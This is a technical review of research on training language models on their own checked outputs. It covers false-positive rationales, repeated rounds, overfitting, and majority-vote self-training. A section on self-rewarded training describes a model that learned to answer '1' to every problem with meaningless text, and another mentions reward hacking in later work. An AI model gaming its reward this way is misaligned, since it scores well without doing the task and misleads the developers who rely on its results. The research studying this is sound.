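On mathematics, the papers mostly agree. When Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. But the solution they print to illustrate the improvement is a false positive. The problem asks for the area of a region that is a square with diagonals of length 3. The model described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area, 4.5.

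Yu and colleagues' puzzles also show where the theorem stops applying. If a model determines its answer before it writes the rationale, $a$ equals $g$, as in Chang and colleagues' case of a model that can look back at the question, and the reward doesn't favour sound reasoning. This doesn't explain why the measures fell on some tasks instead of staying the same. Perhaps a longer rationale is more likely to confuse the model, so a short and empty one passes more often.

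Competition mathematics favours Wen and colleagues' result because its answers are hard to get without working through the problem. Puzzles with a learnable shortcut are less favourable, and so are multiple-choice questions, on which Jang and colleagues saw accuracy rise while correct reasoning became less common. The starting model probably matters too. Wen and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, most tasks ended with low scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while more ended with high SR for the 7-billion-parameter model. In the main experiments, tasks that started with low scores tended to end with low scores. No experiment here varies both task and model size over the full range, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

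Even in mathematics, models fail to improve on some problems. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that small models solved less than 10 percent of the time before training. On 17 to 30 percent of these problems, depending on the model, the model sometimes earned a reward during training but still solved them less than 10 percent of the time at the end. The right answers often came with incoherent or wrong steps.

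When Chen and colleagues gave the problems with lucky solutions as many correct attempts per batch as the others, they still lagged behind. The updates from these problems had little in common with the updates from other problems. So the model didn't seem to learn anything from the lucky solutions that it could use elsewhere, but it didn't replace them with sound ones either. In longer runs, rewards on some of these problems suddenly rose while accuracy on separate test problems fell, which could mean that the model was memorizing the training problems.

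### What carries over to expert iteration

Learning from failures may matter less for accuracy than it seems. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO, which learns from both successes and failures, with RAFT, a form of repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning that trains only on successes and continues from the current model. RAFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6 percent to 52.3 percent, and GRPO raised it to 56.3 percent. With two corrections from reinforcement learning that keep updates stable, RAFT reached 56.1 percent. The researchers didn't check the rationales, so their results don't show whether the two methods leave the same share of false positives.

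Both methods depend on $a$ being larger than $g$, so an expert-iteration loop should have the same problem as RLVR on tasks where the model can settle on an answer before it writes the rationale. The speed of any change is harder to predict from RLVR, because GRPO stops learning from a problem once every attempt passes, while a simple expert-iteration loop keeps training on those attempts, including those with flawed reasoning.

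Xiong and colleagues also found that training only on successes quickly made the model's attempts less varied. RAFT improved faster than GRPO early on and then fell behind. Repeated training on successes might therefore make a model settle sooner on one way of solving a problem, which is good if the method is sound and bad if it is a shortcut.

The most useful lesson for expert iteration is probably to start with good rationales. Yu and colleagues needed only 64 examples per experiment to change how their models reasoned during later training. In DeepMind's grade-school experiments, the loop that began with human solutions ended with fewer trace errors than the one that began with a prompt.

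## Repeating the loop when the right answers are known

Most of the experiments so far measured flawed reasoning only at the end of training, so they can't show whether it grows with the number of rounds. Chang and colleagues counted flawed rationales after every round and found that their share fell, but they used small models in which each step could depend only on the one before. Larger studies of repeated rounds have mostly tracked accuracy, along with the variety of the model's solutions and its performance on unfamiliar problems, which give only indirect evidence about flawed reasoning. If training spreads a shortcut that passes the answer check, accuracy won't fall on the training problems but may fall on new ones, where the shortcut can fail.

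### Accuracy from round to round

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, repeated the loop with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and the Python tasks in MBPP. The first round was ordinary fine-tuning on the correct responses that came with each dataset. Later rounds used no human solutions. In each one, the current model wrote 50 solutions per problem, an answer check sorted them by correctness, and training continued from that model.

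The researchers compared two ways of using the sorted solutions. Iterative fine-tuning trains the model only on the correct ones. Preference training, done here with direct preference optimization (DPO), pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem and trains the model to favour the correct one. The table gives test accuracy after round one and in each method's best later round.

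| Model | Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | round one | 65.4% | 41.6% | 5.9% | 19.0% |
| | fine-tuning | 72.2% | 53.9% | 8.1% | 21.4% |
| | preference training | 73.4% | 48.5% | 6.6% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B | round one | 73.4% | 61.8% | 11.6% | 35.2% |
| | fine-tuning | 77.8% | 68.9% | 15.4% | 35.8% |
| | preference training | 79.9% | 71.0% | 15.3% | 37.0% |
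| Llama-3-8B | round one | 75.4% | 66.4% | 15.3% | 44.2% |
| | fine-tuning | 78.1% | 69.1% | 18.7% | 44.8% |
| | preference training | 79.0% | 71.0% | 15.7% | 46.4% |

Every model improved on every dataset, but by very different amounts. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B gained 12.3 points from fine-tuning on its own successes, while Llama-3-8B, which started much higher, gained only 2.7. Two of the gains on MBPP were 0.6 points, or three of the 500 test problems. The researchers picked each method's best round by its test score, so gains that small could easily be luck.

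Preference training did better than fine-tuning in 8 of the 12 comparisons but worse on MATH for all three models. Wu and colleagues tentatively suggest that preference training works best when the round-one model gets more than half its samples right. A third version, which alternated between the two methods, also improved accuracy in every case.

With all of these methods, accuracy tended to level off or dip slightly after four or five rounds. A dip could come from a buildup of reasoning errors or from overfitting, but the study checked only final answers, so it couldn't distinguish the two.

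### Problems the first model could already solve

Wu and colleagues wanted to find out what the later rounds had taught Mistral-7B. They collected "improvement problems", test problems that the round-one model got wrong but a later model got right with its most probable answer. They then gave the round-one model up to 64 attempts at each problem. With more attempts, it solved nearly all of them at least once.

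One GSM8K problem from the preference-training run asks how many grams of chips a person can eat with 200 calories left for the day. A 300-gram bag has five servings of 250 calories each. The early model's most probable answer was 1,050 grams, which it got by subtracting 200 calories from the 1,250 in the bag and labeling the result as grams. But in some solutions sampled in the early rounds, the model calculated that 200 calories is 0.16 of the bag, or 48 grams. In a later round, 48 grams became the most probable answer.

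The researchers conclude that repeated training mostly helps a model choose right answers it could already produce, and hardly teaches it to solve new problems. This is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Random guesses rarely work on GSM8K or MATH, but flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer, and Wen and colleagues found that many of a base model's successes over hundreds of attempts came about this way. Some of the round-one model's successes were probably false positives too. If so, the later rounds taught it more than the near-perfect score suggests.

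### Less variety and mixed transfer

Wu and colleagues also measured how varied the 50 solutions to each problem were. They calculated the share of distinct word sequences, how much the solutions differed in meaning (using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors), and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations. All three measures fell over the rounds with every training method, among both correct and incorrect solutions.

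The loss of variety is probably real, although some of this fall could come from how variety is measured. As accuracy rises, each problem has more correct solutions, and a larger set tends to have a lower share of distinct equations because some of them repeat. But the share also fell among incorrect solutions, even though that set shrinks as accuracy rises, which should push its share up.

For unfamiliar problems, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on the algebra problems in MATH. Accuracy fell as the rounds went on with iterative fine-tuning and with the alternating version, but rose with preference training. They also calculated a "group disparity" from accuracy at the easiest and hardest of the five difficulty levels:

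$$\text{group disparity} = \frac{\text{accuracy at level 1} - \text{accuracy at level 5}}{\text{accuracy at level 1}}$$

This disparity grew with all three methods. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that even preference training improved accuracy on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. The measure doesn't quite support that, because it can grow even when accuracy rises on both. If accuracy rose from 20 to 30 percent at level 1 and from 5 to 6 percent at level 5, the disparity would grow from 0.75 to 0.80.

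The researchers also trained Llama-2-70B on GSM8K for five rounds, using the alternating version. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked and then declined after the fourth round, and variety fell, much as it had in the smaller models. But accuracy on MATH went up. The researchers suspect that larger models generalize better from this kind of training. They also trained this model differently from the smaller ones, adjusting a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones, which might have protected its other abilities.

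Any of these losses could occur without an increase in reasoning errors. A model that settles on one sound method for each problem has less variety but no more errors. Poor results on MATH could come from habits that suit grade-school problems but don't work in algebra. Wu and colleagues didn't read the rationales, so the share of false positives could have risen or fallen as variety fell.

### When training and test accuracy come apart

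Later rounds of ReST-EM improved performance in mathematics but reduced it in programming. Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH and, separately, on 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a programming dataset. They sampled 32 solutions per problem for MATH and 64 for APPS.

On MATH, the largest model reached 41.0 percent in round two and 41.9 percent in round three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3 percent. Repeating the loop therefore seems to help more than extra sampling, probably because the improved model solves problems that the original one couldn't. The advantage is small, however, and MATH has 5,000 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Results also vary between training runs. In another experiment, the model did slightly worse with 4,000 training questions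 than with 2,000, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs to see how much of this was noise.

On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered accuracy on the APPS test problems and on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising roughly linearly for both APPS and MATH, so the gap between training and test accuracy widened. Singh and colleagues blame overfitting, and note that APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

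Overfitting could also make the answer check a worse filter, because a model that remembers the answer to a training problem can give it even when its rationale is flawed. This applies more to MATH, where the answer is short enough to remember, than to APPS, where tests run the whole program. Nobody measured whether this happened in these experiments, but a widening gap between training and test accuracy is at least a reason to look at the rationales.

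Three rounds didn't damage the MATH model in the other ways the researchers tested. It solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts they tried, and its accuracy with majority voting over 64 samples rose from 44.0 to 48.8 percent. It showed no major decline on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks. On a Hungarian high-school final exam, graded by people, it did better than every other model in the comparison except GPT-4. The exam was the only test in the study that gave credit for the steps in a solution, but it covered only the finished model, so it can't show a trend over rounds.

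### Why the first round does most of the work

If the answer check never made a mistake and fine-tuning copied the kept solutions exactly, then after one round the model would correctly solve every training problem it had solved at least once before. In round two, all its solutions to those problems would pass the check, so the training set would stay the same.

Real fine-tuning is less exact, and what a model learns from one problem can help it solve others. Later rounds can therefore still improve the model, mainly by adding problems it couldn't solve before to the training data. But much of the improvement comes from removing failures, which the first filter already did.

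In their single-round experiments, Yuan and colleagues found that a strong model can produce little new material. For each model, they counted the distinct lists of equations among the correct solutions in 100 samples per GSM8K problem.

| Model | Correct solutions per problem | Distinct solutions per problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9% | 41.7% |
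| LLaMA-13B | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6% | 54.5% |

The 33-billion-parameter model got far more of its samples right, but most were copies of one another, and training on them did not improve it. The counts in the third column seem to include the human solution, since a single sample from the 7-billion-parameter model gives an average of 1.17. If so, 100 samples from the largest model added fewer than two new solutions per problem. Yuan and colleagues think the largest model had overfitted the training set. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 raised its count to 4.77, still below the smaller models' counts.

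Even these counts overstate the variety, because 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 count as different equations. The counts also grow slowly with more samples. For LLaMA-7B, increasing the samples from 12 to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions from 2.20 to 5.25.

Pooling solutions from four models worked much better. The pool had 12.84 distinct solutions per problem, and LLaMA-7B reached 49.3 percent after training on it. Adding the 33-billion-parameter model's solutions raised the count only to 13.65 and barely changed the results.

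A model that has been through several rounds is in a similar position to Yuan and colleagues' largest model, though they didn't repeat the loop. It gets most of the training problems right and writes much the same solution each time, so the next training set looks a lot like the last one, even if every rationale in it is sound.

### Proofs that a checker verifies at every step

Researchers can test this with formal theorem proving, which removes nearly all false positives from the loop. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a programming language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks each step. A proof can't reach its conclusion through two mistakes that cancel out, because the kernel would reject the first one.

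In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) used expert iteration to adapt a 7-billion-parameter prover from competition problems to optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function. The model proposes one step at a time, Lean returns the new state of the proof, and a search explores the most promising branches. The steps of each completed proof become training data. The statements to prove came from Mathlib (Lean's mathematics library), two textbooks and nearly 7,000 problems translated from ordinary language.

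The researchers tested the prover on 400 optimization problems. Two rounds of expert iteration raised pass@1 from 13.25 to 28.75 percent and pass@32 from 32 to 50 percent. Rounds after the first brought smaller gains.

So returns can shrink without false positives. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns to solve the easy and moderately difficult problems in the first round, leaving the hard ones, whose longer proofs give it less room for error. Returns may also have shrunk because the early training introduced the model to a new subject, which could happen only once. A plateau by itself is therefore not evidence of false positives, though they may still have contributed to the plateaus on GSM8K or MATH.

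Lean's guarantee has limits. It covers the formal statement, so if a model mistranslates a problem from ordinary language, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong thing. And a valid step may not be a useful one. In one inequality, the sum contains terms of the form

$$u_i\log(u_i/v_i) - u_i + v_i$$

and the goal is to show that the total is at least zero. Splitting off the $v_i$ terms is allowed, and it is easy to prove that they are positive. But what remains may be negative, so that branch can never be completed.

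Training only on successful proofs does little to discourage such steps. Li and colleagues therefore added preference training, which teaches the model to prefer steps from completed proofs over steps that did not lead to a proof. This raised pass@1 from 28.75 to 37.75 percent and pass@32 from 50 to 55.25 percent. Unlike Wu and colleagues' models on MATH, the finished prover kept its abilities outside the training subject. Its pass@32 on competition problems stayed about the same, and it solved 49 problems instead of 42 on a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

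### What fresh data changes

Some errors can grow from round to round without any shortcut, because the model trains on a limited sample each round and learns the chance patterns in it. In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) work out how fast this happens when a model trains on a mixture of real data and its own output. Their simplified language model only estimates the probability of each possible next token in a given context, and they don't filter its output by checking answers.

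Let $R_t$ be the expected squared error of these probabilities after round $t$, $n_t$ the number of samples in that round, and $\alpha_t$ the share of them that is fresh real data. Then

$$R_t = (1-\alpha_t)^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{n_t}\Big)R_{t-1} + \frac{n_0R_0}{n_t}$$

The first term is the error inherited from the previous model, and fresh data reduces it. The second is the error from drawing a new finite sample. With 1,000 samples in every round, the formula gives the following errors as multiples of the starting error $R_0$.

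| Share of fresh data | After 5 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 96 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A small share of fresh data makes a modest difference over five rounds and an enormous one in the long run. If the number of samples also grows each round, a constant share of fresh data eventually removes the error. Without fresh data, larger samples can slow the rise in error but can't bring it below its starting value. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds can't do so either. With samples of constant size, the error still rises, but to no more than about 2.6 times its starting value.

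Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a small version of GPT-2 on film plots from Wikipedia. When each new model trained only on the previous model's text, predictions of real plots became much worse. When the researchers kept all the earlier data, predictions became only slightly worse. They also tried two mixtures with fresh plots and report that one improved the model, but their description is inconsistent about which one.

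The models in the experiments by Wu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues improved over several rounds without new human data. This doesn't contradict the theory, because each round checked the model's output against stored answers, which brought in outside information. A loop that takes its answers from the model's own majority vote gets no outside information and can collapse.

The check doesn't select for or against features that don't affect the answer, such as a harmless false remark in a rationale, so the formula should roughly apply to them. In the earlier example, where half of the rationales share such a feature and each round keeps 1,000 rationales, the typical error would grow from 1.6 percentage points to 3.9 after five more rounds and 15.5 after 100 more. With 10 percent fresh human solutions in each round, it would never exceed about 3.6 points. This drift is therefore a minor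 concern in experiments of three to five rounds, but it could matter in a loop that runs for years.

The stored answers are also the same in every round, while the theory assumes real data that the model hasn't seen before. That may be why the small APPS dataset was exhausted so quickly. New problems with known answers would probably help more than further solutions to old ones.

Human data doesn't always help, though. When Li and colleagues trained their prover directly on formal versions of textbook proofs, it solved fewer problems than before. Every step in those proofs was valid, but their style differed from what the prover had learned, and it began to propose valid steps that didn't advance the proof. Having the prover search for its own proofs of the same kinds of statement worked better. Singh and colleagues similarly found that, on about 5,000 MATH problems, training on one model-written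 solution per problem gave better results than training on one human solution. They suspect this is because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

Fresh human solutions may thus limit drift but lower accuracy in the short run. None of these studies varied the share of human solutions in a loop with an answer check, so the best mixture is unclear.

### A single round that lowered test performance

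A loop can also do harm straight away. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, trained models to recommend short videos. The model receives a user's viewing history and a list of candidate videos, all as short codes without titles or descriptions. It writes a rationale and then ranks ten candidates. One candidate is a video the user liked, shared or watched at length. The model scores 1 for ranking that video first, 0.5 for ranking it third, and 0 for ranking it below fifth.

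The researchers first fine-tuned models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on rationales and rankings from Google's Gemini. They then continued training from the fine-tuned model with one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model made eight attempts at each of 6,000 prompts, and the researchers kept the first valid attempt that put the right video at the top, if there was one.

| Training | 1.7B model | 8B model |
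|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Gemini's rationales | 0.225 | 0.237 |
| Then rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 0.223 | 0.211 |
| Or RLVR, reward for first place only | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Or RLVR, reward graded by rank | 0.231 | 0.277 |

The smaller model's change is well within the noise. The larger model's score fell by 0.026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.047. This interval accounts for the choice of the 400 test users but not for variation between training runs, so a second run might give a different result.

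Tang and colleagues don't establish why the score fell, but luck may be part of the reason. With 30 candidates, the most common number in training, a random ranking puts the right video first one time in 30, and at least one of eight independent random rankings does so about 24 percent of the time. The model did better than random, but some of the kept rationales probably explained lucky picks. The starting model had also learned from rationales that Gemini wrote when it already knew the right video, much as in STaR's rationalization.

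The all-or-nothing filter may also be part of the explanation, because it keeps only first-place rankings and discards the information in near misses. RLVR didn't help the larger model either when only first place earned a reward, but it helped a lot when second to fifth place earned partial credit.

A good ranking didn't guarantee an accurate rationale. Tang and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the graded reward, ranked videos about as well as Gemini. But when the researchers had Anthropic's Claude compare the two models' rationales for 100 users, it preferred Gemini's statements about individual videos for 66 users and the smaller model's for none. Only Gemini could read descriptions of the videos. In one case, the smaller model recommended a video as a summary of a novel that appeared nowhere in the candidates or the user's history. The researchers didn't make the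 same comparison before RLVR, so this doesn't show that the training caused the errors.

### Restarting or continuing

The larger recommendation model got worse after further training that started from an already fine-tuned model, and Mistral-7B lost accuracy on MATH while each round started from the previous round's model. Neither study included a version that restarted from the original model, so they can't show whether continuing from a trained model caused the declines.

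Two studies compared restarting and continuing directly, and a different option did better in each. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with a PaLM 2 model for programming, the two gave similar accuracy on APPS, the task the model was trained on, but restarting was substantially better on HumanEval. In Koh and colleagues' rerun of STaR, continuing gave the higher average accuracy.

These results are compatible if continued updates let a model specialize further, which helps on the training task and can hurt on others. The prover from Li and colleagues is a partial counterexample, because it did as well or better outside optimization even after continued updates. But its training data covered a much wider range of mathematics than GSM8K does, and the researchers designed their preference training to limit forgetting.

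Restarting looks like the safer default for a developer who needs the model to keep its other abilities. The case for it as a protection against flawed reasoning is weaker, because neither comparison measured false positives and the restarted model can still learn the previous model's habits from the solutions that model wrote.

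## Repeating the loop when the model supplies the answers

In the loops with stored answers, accuracy levelled off after a few rounds. But many problems have no stored answer, and paying experts to write answers is expensive. A cheap substitute is majority voting, where the developer treats the model's most common answer as correct.

A vote ignores the reasoning steps, as an answer check does, so it too lets false positives through. It can also reward attempts that end in a wrong answer, which a correct answer key can't do.

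### Six votes out of ten

Suppose the model makes ten attempts at the ticket problem, where Sam's change is $3. Some forget the drink, as attempt B did, and answer 6. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the accepted answer and 0 if it doesn't. As in GRPO, training favours attempts with a positive advantage, which here is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other nine.

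| Ten attempts | Accepted answer comes from | Advantage of answering 3 | Advantage of answering 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six answer 3, four answer 6 | answer key | +0.44 | −0.67 |
| Six answer 3, four answer 6 | majority vote | +0.44 | −0.67 |
| Four answer 3, six answer 6 | answer key | +0.67 | −0.44 |
| Four answer 3, six answer 6 | majority vote | −0.67 | +0.44 |

The vote has the same effect as the answer key when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, the sign of every adjustment flips, and training makes the model more likely to leave out the drink.

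The next vote is then more lopsided. If the model answers 6 in 60 percent of its attempts and 3 in the rest, 6 wins a ten-attempt vote about 73 percent of the time, with ties broken at random. If it answers 6 in 70 percent of attempts, 6 wins 90 percent of the time, and at 80 percent it wins 98 percent of the time. So the right answer has a fair chance of winning some of the early votes but almost no chance later. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this feedback as a race between the leading answers in which the winner is settled early.

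Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would eliminate the answer 3 even faster. The training set would contain six solutions with the answer 6 and none with the answer 3, so a model that copied it exactly would never produce 3 again.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average effect for a problem with two possible answers and three attempts per vote. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives the right answer, the expected push on the log-odds of that answer is

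$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

With an answer key, the same calculation gives $p(1-p)$, which always favours the right answer. Voting multiplies this by $2p-1$, which is negative whenever the model is wrong more than half the time. The result is +0.048 at $p = 0.6$ and −0.048 at $p = 0.4$, so voting can strengthen a wrong answer as much as a right one.

### How often the majority is wrong

A majority vote picks a wrong answer only when wrong attempts agree with each other. If four of ten attempts give the correct answer, 3, and the other six give six different wrong answers, the vote still picks 3.

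In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's mistakes are distributed. They repeatedly sampled solutions to problems in the DeepMath set from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. The model almost always solved about 40 percent of the problems and almost always failed on about 18 percent. For problems with both right and wrong attempts, they also measured how varied the wrong answers were using Shannon entropy, which is zero if all the wrong answers are the same and rises as they spread out.

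Harder problems tended to have more varied wrong answers (a correlation of 0.55), which should help voting because any single wrong answer is less likely to win. Part of the correlation is probably an artefact, because easier problems have fewer wrong attempts, and a problem with only one can't show any variety.

But on some problems, the model failed frequently and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, so a vote would reward the mistake. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a systematic misunderstanding or a strong bias towards one wrong solution. The stored answer might be wrong in a few cases, but that probably doesn't explain all of them.

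With an answer key, a developer can even train a model on such mistakes. TrajFusion, a method from Deng and colleagues, builds a training example from one or more wrong attempts, short prompts to reconsider, and a final correct attempt. With 15,000 training examples, Llama-3-8B reached 36.6 percent on MATH, compared with 29.5 percent after ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In a separate test, varied mistakes helped more than repeats of the most common one (43.2 against 40.7 percent on MATH). The method needs the key because a vote would put the common mistake at the end of the example as the solution.

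### Self-rewarded training: early gains

The main experiment on repeated voting comes from the 2025 paper that introduced self-rewarded training (SRT). It used two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. For each problem, the model wrote 32 attempts at a temperature of 1.0, and attempts that matched the majority answer earned a reward of 1. The training algorithm calculated advantages as in the ticket example, and a penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

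The researchers ran SRT separately on three sets of mathematics problems: MATH-12K, AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and the harder DAPO set. For comparison, they trained the same models with the stored answers. They tested the models on problems outside the training data, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

At first, SRT did about as well as answer-key training. Trained on MATH-12K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about as much on all four test sets from its own votes as from the answer key. Over ten passes through the old AIME problems, its votes worked as well as the answer key or better. The larger model was also stable on MATH-12K but had mixed results on AIME.

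The votes also became more accurate as training went on, so the model was giving itself better labels. The researchers also ran SRT directly on test problems, without using their answers. Afterward, majority voting over 32 attempts was somewhat more accurate than with the original model, which means SRT did more than make single attempts agree with the vote the model could already produce.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) proposes that training on partly wrong votes works because each update combines many problems, and mistakes that push the model in unrelated directions mostly cancel out. On this account, the harm depends on how far the wrong labels push in the same direction, not on how many there are. Answer-key training still ended with higher majority accuracy on new problems, and vote training mainly made single attempts more reliable.

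The early gains in accuracy don't prove that the votes supplied useful information, because Ding notes that even random or spurious rewards can improve some base models. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) recommends checking such gains across models, but both models in the SRT experiments came from the Qwen family.

### The collapse

On DAPO, accuracy on the test problems rose at first and then suddenly fell, while accuracy under answer-key training kept improving steadily. The larger model also collapsed on DAPO. The penalty for drifting from the original model rose sharply at about the time accuracy fell, but it was too weak to prevent the drift.

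After 1,200 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered every problem with 1, surrounded by meaningless text. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5, of which there are 8. The original model had started to work through it by finding the largest square in range. The trained model wrote "espionage", a dash and 1. For a problem about a long sum of cubes, it wrote "drained", then 1, then "Zac MemoryStream". The original model had also got that sum wrong, but it had tried to calculate it.

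A model can reach this state without solving anything, in the following way:

1. An attempt's reward depends on whether its final answer matches the other attempts at the same problem. Apart from the drift penalty, nothing else counts.
2. A model therefore earns the full reward on a problem if it always gives the same answer, whatever that answer is.
3. Solving every problem reliably would achieve this. So would answering 1 to everything, which is much easier to learn because the model can ignore the problem.
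4. If 1 is already a fairly common answer, it wins some votes. Each win makes it more likely on other problems too, where it then wins more votes.
5. Once all attempts agree, the advantages from the vote are all zero, so the model has no reason to change back.

A model gains more reward from the shortcut on hard problems. If its attempts at these problems agree only 40 percent of the time, it earns an average reward of 0.4 by trying to solve them and a reward of 1 by always answering "1". Scoring against an answer key would reward that constant answer only on problems where "1" is correct.

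It also makes sense that the rationales turned into gibberish. Once no step affects the final answer, the vote no longer favors one rationale over another, so the text can turn into anything. The text became more random as the answer became fixed.

### Why many problems are more dangerous than a few

The wrong majority in the ticket example explains how training can go wrong on one problem, but not why thousands of problems with different majority answers would all end up with the same answer.

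The number of training problems seems to matter. When the SRT researchers trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer for nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. In the work whose results Ding sets out to explain, He and colleagues (2026) found that training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended task.

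Ding's explanation is that problems share the model's weights. Imagine $N$ problems, each with the same two possible answers, such as 1 and 2. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of answering 1 on problem $i$, and let $F$ be the push from the vote. On average, $z_i$ changes at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly a shared habit, such as a preference for the answer 1, affects each problem.

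The first term pushes each problem towards its own majority answer. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term pushes every problem in the same direction and doesn't shrink. If the majority answer is 1 on half the problems and 2 on the other half, the average push starts at zero, but random sampling tips the balance slightly. The imbalance then grows while the leading answer has less than a certain share of the attempts, about 79 percent with three attempts per vote. Above that share, problems resist the common push.

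So there is a race between settling each problem and spreading one answer to all of them. More problems take longer to settle, which gives the shared habit more time to spread. Ding's simulations put the tipping point at about

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

where $F(a)$ is the push at the model's starting confidence and $F^*$, about 0.096, is its largest possible value. The table applies this with an invented value of $\lambda = 0.1$.

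| Starting share of the leading answer | Number of problems that tips the model into collapse |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 190 |
| 60% | about 370 |
| 70% | about 1,900 |
| 75% | about 10,000 |
| 80% or more | no collapse at any number |

The exact numbers mean little because nobody knows $\lambda$ for a real language model, but it is useful to know that the limit rises steeply with confidence. This could explain why MATH-12K didn't cause a collapse despite its size, since its problems are easier and each model's answers presumably agreed with one another more from the start.

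Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Collapse became more common with more training problems. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse entirely, and restoring the direction made collapse return, which is fairly strong evidence for the mechanism in that network. The theory was much less successful at forecasting individual runs. It could rank them by risk, but its yes-or-no predictions were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

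The sharing of wrong answers across problems also fits with *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Early in training, the wrong labels differ from problem to problem, so their effects largely cancel. Once the same wrong answer starts winning the vote on many problems, those labels all push the model in the same direction.

### What delays or prevents it

The SRT researchers tried three countermeasures on DAPO.

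Stopping training early preserves the initial gains but doesn't let the model improve for longer. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same training step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to find when to stop. Holding out 1 percent of the DAPO dataset for this purpose worked well. The known answers are outside information, but they are used only to choose the stopping point.

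**Fixing the labels in advance.** Before training, the researchers had the original model vote once on every problem and kept those answers as the labels. Training became much more stable and reached accuracy comparable to that of SRT. The labels still come from the model, but training can no longer change them, so always answering 1 earns a reward only on problems where the original vote was 1. The method is limited because a wrong label stays wrong for the whole run. The result also counts slightly against the idea that improving votes drive SRT, since votes that never improved did about as well.

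The researchers trained models on only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by how often the original model was right or by how often its attempts agreed. Only the first method needs stored answers. With either method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept improving over three passes through the data and reached accuracy comparable to answer-key training on all of DAPO. The larger model didn't collapse on these subsets either.

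This last result is impressive, but the collapse may only have been delayed. The average reward on the easy problems rose quickly towards 1 and settled at around 0.9, which left little signal for the model to learn anything, including how to cheat. The researchers acknowledge that longer training could still bring on the collapse. A developer who has to leave out the hard problems also gives up the ones where new ability would be most valuable.

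Work from 2026 mostly changes the reward instead. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses all of the model's answers, not only the most common one. It weights each answer based on how common it is, gives less weight to problems with little agreement, and penalizes every attempt when agreement is very low. In the ticket example with six wrong answers and four right ones, weights in proportion to the votes would be 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. This slows the loss of the right answer, but the wrong answer still has the larger weight, and if nine attempts out of ten agreed on it, the method would give the problem more weight. The method seems best suited to weak majorities and least suited to the confident, repeated mistakes that Deng and colleagues found.

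Wu, Tan and colleagues address those cases more directly in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They observe that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority, so they have the model reflect on the candidate answers before choosing one as the label. In the ticket example, this could lead the model to choose the answer from the four correct attempts if it is better at noticing a forgotten drink than at remembering to include it. But reflection brings in no outside facts about the problem, so if the same misunderstanding affects both the model's solutions and its judgment, reflection will confirm the mistake.

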